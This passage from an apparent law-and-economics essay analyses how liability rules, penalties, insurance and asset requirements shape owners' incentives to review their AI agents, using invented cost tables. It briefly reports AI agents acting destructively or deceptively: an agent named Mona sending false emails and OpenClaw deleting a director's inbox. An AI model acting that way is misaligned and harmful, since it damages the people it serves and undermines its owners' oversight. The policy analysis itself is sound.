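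The cases also treat a repeated violation more harshly than a first one. Mona's second false email, the rats in Baltimore after the letter about Philadelphia, and Waymo's cars passing school buses after the company had reassured the district are all harder to excuse than the earlier violations. Almost every branch of law gives an owner a reason to respond to a warning, but only some give the owner a reason to look for warnings.

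Some rules make people liable because of their position, such as being the seller of a sandwich or the owner of a polluted site, and they cannot avoid liability by staying uninvolved. Other rules depend on what a person knew or controlled, so staying uninvolved can protect them, as it does for parent companies and in fraud cases.

The seriousness of the harm does not explain this difference. The same load of grease and oven cleaner does the same damage to the lake whoever arranged its disposal, but Andon Labs can be liable if it arranged the disposal itself, and may not be if a subsidiary signed the contract.

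### One AI agent for one year

An example with invented numbers shows how much these rules affect an owner's decision. Suppose the owner of one AI agent is choosing how closely to review its work over a year, and each violation does €100,000 of harm.

| Review | Cost of review | Chance of a violation | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 10% | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Weekly | €2,000 | 4% | €4,000 | €6,000 |
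| Approval of every action | €7,000 | 1% | €1,000 | €8,000 |

The expected harm is the chance of a violation multiplied by €100,000. Weekly review is best for everyone taken together. Approving every action prevents more violations, but it costs €5,000 more than weekly review and reduces expected harm by only another €3,000.

The owner, however, decides based on its own costs. Suppose it cares only about money, treats a 10% chance of losing €100,000 the same as losing €10,000, and knows all these figures. The next table shows its yearly cost for each kind of review.

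| Rule | None | Weekly | Every action | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict or vicarious liability | €10,000 | €6,000 | €8,000 | Weekly |
| Negligence, with weekly review as reasonable care | €10,000 | €2,000 | €7,000 | Weekly |
| Liability only for owners that take part | €0 | €6,000 | €8,000 | None |
| Liability on the developer alone | €0 | €2,000 | €7,000 | None |
| Strict liability, owner with €30,000 in assets | €3,000 | €3,200 | €7,300 | None |

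Under strict liability, the owner's costs equal the total costs, so the owner makes the best choice. Vicarious liability gives the same result if the court counts each of these violations as a wrong by the AI agent.

Negligence also leads to weekly review, but the owner pays only the €2,000 for the review, and victims bear the €4,000 cost of the violations that still happen. If an AI agent earns its owner €5,000 a year before these costs, the owner keeps €3,000 under negligence and runs it, although it would be better not to, because the total cost is €6,000. Under strict liability the owner would lose €1,000 a year and would switch it off.

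Negligence also depends on the judge choosing the right standard. If the judge considered it reasonable to do no review, the owner would do none. Requiring approval of every action would do less damage in this example, because keeping the weekly review and paying for the accidents (€6,000) would be cheaper for the owner than complying (€7,000).

Ramakrishnan doubts that negligence has to ignore whether to run an AI agent at all, since courts can find it careless to do something in the first place. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan is replying to Gabriel Weil, who thinks a negligence claim fails when no known precaution would have prevented an AI model's behaviour. This is a good reply when a developer releases a dangerous model, but it helps less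 when a café owner reviews their AI agent every week.

### Owners that stay out and developers that pay

If only owners that take part are liable, the owner pays nothing as long as it does nothing. Weekly review would cost it €2,000 in wages and €4,000 in expected damages, so it would lose money by reviewing even if the review itself were free. The florist who buys her whole kitchen service from Pion is in roughly this position for vicarious liability, and so is a parent company that might start giving orders about its subsidiary's waste. In practice, other rules reduce the effect. The florist, for example, is still strictly liable for the sandwiches she makes.

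Liability on the developer alone has a similar result for a different reason. Reviewing the AI agent does not expose the owner to liability, but it saves money only for the developer. The review costs the owner €2,000 and would reduce the developer's damages by €6,000 a year, so both could gain from a deal. The developer could, for example, take €3,000 off the yearly fee of an owner that reviews, provided it could check that the review took place.

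Alternatively, the developer could recover part of the damages from the owner. An owner that has to pay a fixed share of every award will choose weekly review if the share is more than a third. If it has to pay only when it has neglected the review, a share of a fifth is enough, because an owner that reviews then pays nothing. A contract can create either arrangement. Laws that cancel such contracts, as the Future of Life Institute's proposal on catastrophes would, also remove this reason to review.

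### Owners without the money to pay

In the last row of the table, the owner has only €30,000. It can't lose more than that, so a violation that does €100,000 of harm costs it no more than one that does €30,000. Without review, it expects to lose €3,000. Weekly review would reduce the expected loss to €1,200 but cost €2,000, for a total of €3,200.

Shavell (1986) analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, using the same two amounts in dollars. He found that people and companies with too few assets take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. In the example above, an AI agent that earns €3,500 a year is worth running for this owner, although its expected harm is €10,000.

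Shavell also found that negligence handles the problem better than strict liability. Under negligence, the owner with €30,000 reviews, because spending €2,000 on review removes its liability and avoids an expected loss of €3,000. Under strict liability, review only makes liability less likely, so the owner needs more than about €33,000 in assets for weekly review to be worthwhile, compared with €20,000 under negligence. Negligence therefore does better in this example, but only for owners with assets between those amounts. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, dispute the usual view that negligence handles insolvent defendants better.

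AI agents probably make the problem worse, because an owner can copy one cheaply. A florist who opens ten shops with the same software may still have only €30,000 to pay claims against all of them. The ten agents are also likely to make the same mistake at about the same time, so the first claimant could take all the money and leave nothing for the others.

Developers can also run out of money if the harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can reduce the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. He argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to spend $50 million or $200 million, because a court might then find that it had taken reasonable care.

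On his figures, this appears to work only up to a point. A developer that takes no precautions expects to lose $100 million (2% of $5 billion), so it will never spend $200 million to avoid liability, although that is by far the best option for everyone else. It would choose the $50 million option if the court treated that as reasonable care, but if the court insisted on the $200 million option, it would take the cheapest precautions and risk bankruptcy.

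Ramakrishnan also suggests that after a disaster but before the judgment, a developer that expects to go bankrupt might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little more to lose. Similarly, an owner with a lawsuit pending over one café could be tempted to open three more.

### When oversight creates evidence

So far every violation in the example has been discovered. In reality many would not be, and an owner that reviews its AI agent may make discovery more likely, because the reviewer writes reports, sends worried messages to colleagues and can later testify. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, applied this point to companies whose employees commit crimes.

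Suppose the authorities discover 20% of violations if nobody reviews the AI agent and 80% if somebody does. The owner is strictly liable for €100,000. Without review, the owner expects to pay 10% × 20% × €100,000, or €2,000. With weekly review, it pays €2,000 for the review and expects to pay another 4% × 80% × €100,000, or €3,200, for a total of €5,200. The review prevents more than half of the violations but makes the owner €3,200 worse off.

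Raising the fine, the usual remedy for low detection, backfires here. The owner expects to pay 2% of the fine without review and 3.2% with weekly review, so no fine can make weekly review the cheaper option. A fine above about €583,000 would lead the owner to approve every action (if the authorities still discovered 80% of violations), which is more review than the harm justifies. Hamdani and Klement reach a related conclusion about professional firms: harsh penalties on the firm may discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

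In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls. The recordings discourage fraud, but they also help the government prove the fraud that still happens. Investigators used taped conversations from the trading firm Princeton Newport as evidence of the firm's alleged wrongdoing.

Only some precautions have this drawback. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that prevent misconduct without affecting its detection, such as locks and cash controls, from measures that make detection more likely, such as monitoring and investigation. Strict liability works well for the first kind and badly for the second. An owner under strict liability should therefore be willing to block payments to unlicensed hauliers but reluctant to pay someone to review old emails and record the problems in them.

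Employees behave better under monitoring partly because they might be punished. Punishment does not work on Mona, so weekly review reduces violations only if the reviewer changes something, such as Mona's instructions or the tools it can use. Arlen and Kraakman's second worry, that employees will not believe in monitoring they cannot see, hardly applies to Mona.

The other difference is that software can record everything it does at almost no cost, whether or not a human reads the record. If the law required owners to keep these logs and hand them over after an incident, the authorities might discover 80% of violations with or without review by the owner. The owner would then expect to pay €8,000 without review and €5,200 with it, so they would choose to review. A duty to keep logs could remove much of the problem even if the existing penalties stayed the same. The law would also need a separate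 penalty for deleting logs.

### Lower penalties for owners that report

Arlen and Kraakman propose changing the penalties. In their simplest version, a company pays a lower penalty if it monitors properly, investigates what looks wrong and reports what it finds. Otherwise it pays a higher one.

Suppose the penalty is €500,000 for a violation that the owner did not report and €80,000 for one that it found and reported. The authorities still discover 20% of violations if nobody reviews the AI agent. Weekly review finds 80%, and those it misses stay hidden. Without review, the owner expects to pay 10% × 20% × €500,000, or €10,000, in penalties. With review, it pays €2,000 for the reviewer and expects to pay 4% × 80% × €80,000, or €2,560, in penalties, for a total of €4,560. Going without review now costs more than twice as much.

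An owner that finds a violation also needs a reason to report it. Reporting costs €80,000, while keeping quiet costs €500,000 if the authorities find out anyway. Even with a 20% chance of discovery, keeping quiet has an expected cost of €100,000, so reporting is cheaper. The chance is probably higher than 20% once a reviewer knows about the violation and might tell someone.

A penalty of €80,000 is, however, a little too low. Arlen and Kraakman would set the reduced penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection, which is €125,000 here. The owner's yearly cost would then be €6,000, the same as the AI agent's total cost to everyone, so the owner would run only AI agents that are worth running. But €125,000 is more than the €100,000 that staying silent costs the owner, so the owner would stay silent unless the higher penalty rose above €625,000 or the chance of discovery was at least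 25%.

American authorities already use penalties broadly like these. Federal sentencing guidelines have given companies credit for compliance programmes since 1991, and the EPA's audit policy reduces penalties for violations that businesses find and report. Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines' incentives were flawed, but they approved of combining strict liability with a duty to monitor. Both of Arlen's articles helped lead to agreements in which prosecutors drop or postpone charges, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

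Two levels suit fines better than damages. A customer who spent three days in hospital has the same bills whether or not the café reported the cold plate, and it would be unfair to pay them less because the café was honest. So an owner that expects civil claims may still have a reason not to look for problems. Lowering only the fine would help in food law and for the grease, but not for the refund promise, which usually carries no fine.

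### Developers that do not test

Ramakrishnan worries, much as Arlen does, that liability discourages developers from testing their models. Companies that make risky products already have commercial reasons not to study the risks too closely. Liability can add another, because a record of diligent testing can show that the company knew about a danger, and a jury that sees it may award punitive damages on top of compensation. Regulators can at least require makers of chemicals and cars to run tests. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers mostly have no such regulator, although society depends on them to discover what their models might do.

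He adds that strict liability can lead to riskier releases. Suppose a developer can either keep a model on its own servers and log how people use it, or publish the model for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy for a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was involved, so strict liability gives the developer a reason to publish, even though that is more dangerous. Negligence creates the same incentive, but it also gives the developer a reason not to publish, because a jury could find the release itself careless.

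Arlen suggests that legislatures adopt something similar to the two levels of penalty. A developer that harmed somebody and failed to investigate or disclose the harm would pay extra damages, and a developer that had not hired independent experts to look for such risks might too. Arlen doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that developers should have to investigate risks before any harm occurs and that outsiders should have the power to check their work.

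His worry applies to owners in a milder form. The florist is unlikely to discover a new danger in AI models. But if hundreds of owners choose not to record Pion's small failures, Andon Labs could remain unaware of a pattern that any of its engineers would recognise.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance seems the obvious remedy when owners cannot pay for the harm their AI agents cause. An owner with €30,000 will not buy insurance voluntarily, because a fair premium for an unreviewed agent is €10,000 a year and the owner expects to lose only €3,000 without it. Most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

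If the law makes insurance compulsory and the insurer can see how well the owner reviews the AI agent, the owner makes the right choices about how much to review and whether to run the agent at all. The premium is €10,000 without review, €4,000 with weekly review and €1,000 with approval of every action. Adding the cost of review gives the totals in the first table of the example, so the owner chooses weekly review and gives up any AI agent worth less than €6,000 a year.

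If the insurer cannot see the review, the owner pays the same premium with or without it, so the review saves it nothing. An uninsured owner with €50,000 would choose the review, because it would expect to lose €5,000 without it and pay €4,000 in total with it. Full insurance at a fixed premium would lead the same owner to stop reviewing. Shavell warned of this effect in 1986, using the example of a nuclear power company whose insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators.

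An insurer can test a payment block by trying to pay an unlicensed haulier. Checking whether a barista reads Mona's emails before approving them is much harder. The insurer could ask for records of how long each email was open before approval, but a barista can leave an email open without reading it.

Insurers are also unsure what to charge. Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure and author of *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, thinks the law is reasonably clear that owners answer for their AI agents, but that insurers have not settled how to price the risk. He mentions OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that deleted the inbox of a Meta director who works on AI safety. It was difficult to reconstruct what the software had done and why. An insurer with so little evidence may charge every café the same high premium, which would give none of them a reason to review.

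### Minimum assets

The law could instead require owners to have a minimum amount of money before they may run an AI agent. When Shavell wrote in 1986, American states typically required no minimum capital to form a company. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance is better if insurers can observe care. If they cannot, a minimum asset requirement may be better, because owners who meet it still have their own money at risk.

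But such a requirement excludes people regardless of how useful or careful they are. Suppose the florist has €40,000 and her AI agent is worth €15,000 a year to her. Under strict liability she would already choose weekly review, and the total cost would be €6,000. A rule that required €100,000, the full amount of the harm, would force her to give up an AI agent that does far more good than harm. Shavell showed that the best minimum is always below the full harm. In this example, a minimum of a little over €33,000 would be enough to get owners to review weekly, although owners with assets near that minimum would still run too many AI agents.

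A minimum also has to apply to each AI agent rather than to each company, or the ten shops could share one deposit. The rule also has to stop owners from withdrawing the money. Otherwise, an owner could show the regulator €40,000 in January, pay it to itself as a dividend in February, and still formally meet the requirement.

### Personal liability

When a company cannot pay, the law can threaten someone who has more to lose. Shavell lists several ways to do this, including making a parent company liable and imprisoning individuals. Parent liability works only if the parent can influence what happens, which it usually can with an AI agent. Emissions from polluting plants rose after American parent companies gained protection from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs, which supports holding parents liable.

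Suppose the café's head would pay €50,000 to avoid a conviction, and each violation would lead to one. Adding the company's €30,000 puts €80,000 at stake. The expected loss without review is €8,000, and the total cost with weekly review is €5,200, so the head chooses the review. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, explains that managers attract this kind of liability, even for crimes they did not commit themselves, because they have leverage over employees and civil claims have limited effects on how managers behave.

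Fear of conviction can make a manager too cautious. If the manager would pay more than about €137,000 to avoid conviction, approving every action becomes the cheapest choice, even though it costs more than it is worth. Shavell notes that prison is also expensive for the state. A defence for managers who took proper care reduces the pressure to approve everything, because weekly review would then be enough to protect them from conviction.

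Personal liability also must not give managers a reason to avoid learning about violations. The rule in *Park* largely avoids this problem, because a manager can be liable without proof that they knew of the violation.

### Token oversight

A sceptic might object that strict liability will produce only token oversight. The company pays the damages, and the manager, who needs to show that somebody was in charge, has a barista click "approve" two hundred times a day. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) explains the development of corporate criminal law by how companies and the people who act for them shift risk to each other. The risk could easily end up with the barista, since her name is on every approval.

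The objection is right that such reviewers will exist, but the demand for them comes from rules that reward oversight, such as negligence, rather than from simple strict liability. Suppose token review costs €500 a year and prevents nothing. Under simple strict liability, the owner would pay €10,500 in total, which is €500 more than with no review and much more than with real review. Under negligence, if a court mistakes token review for reasonable care, the owner avoids liability by spending €500 instead of the €2,000 that real review costs.

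Two-level penalties have the same weakness if the court checks only whether the owner had a reviewer. An owner with token review would pay €500 for it, plus the reduced penalty of €80,000 in the 20% of cases that the authorities discovered. That comes to €2,100 on average, less than half the €4,560 that honest review costs. Arlen and Kraakman accept that courts will have more trouble judging human effort than judging equipment such as cameras or recorders.

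They also discuss a version in which the penalty depends on whether the company reported the violation, so the court would not have to decide how good the review was. A token reviewer never finds anything to report, so the owner would face the full €500,000 whenever the authorities discovered a violation, and its total cost would be €10,500. A careful owner would sometimes pay the higher penalty too, for violations that its reviewer missed. If the authorities discovered a fifth of those, its costs would rise from €4,560 to €5,360, still about half the cost of token review.

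An owner may also pay for token oversight without meaning to. The students who trusted a faulty flight aid were not pretending to check it, and a barista who is trying hard may miss false names in the same way. The owner, like the court, sees only a list of approvals. The owner could learn more by occasionally adding a false email to the queue and counting how many the barista stops.

The answer would affect how much review the owner should buy. Weekly review costs €2,000, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a violation by more than two percentage points. If a tired reviewer lowers it from 10% to 8.5%, the review prevents only €1,500 of expected harm. An owner under strict liability would then drop the review and spend the money on a payment block or a better fridge. A court applying negligence might still find that owner careless for stopping, if it has read only that careful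 companies review their AI agents every week.
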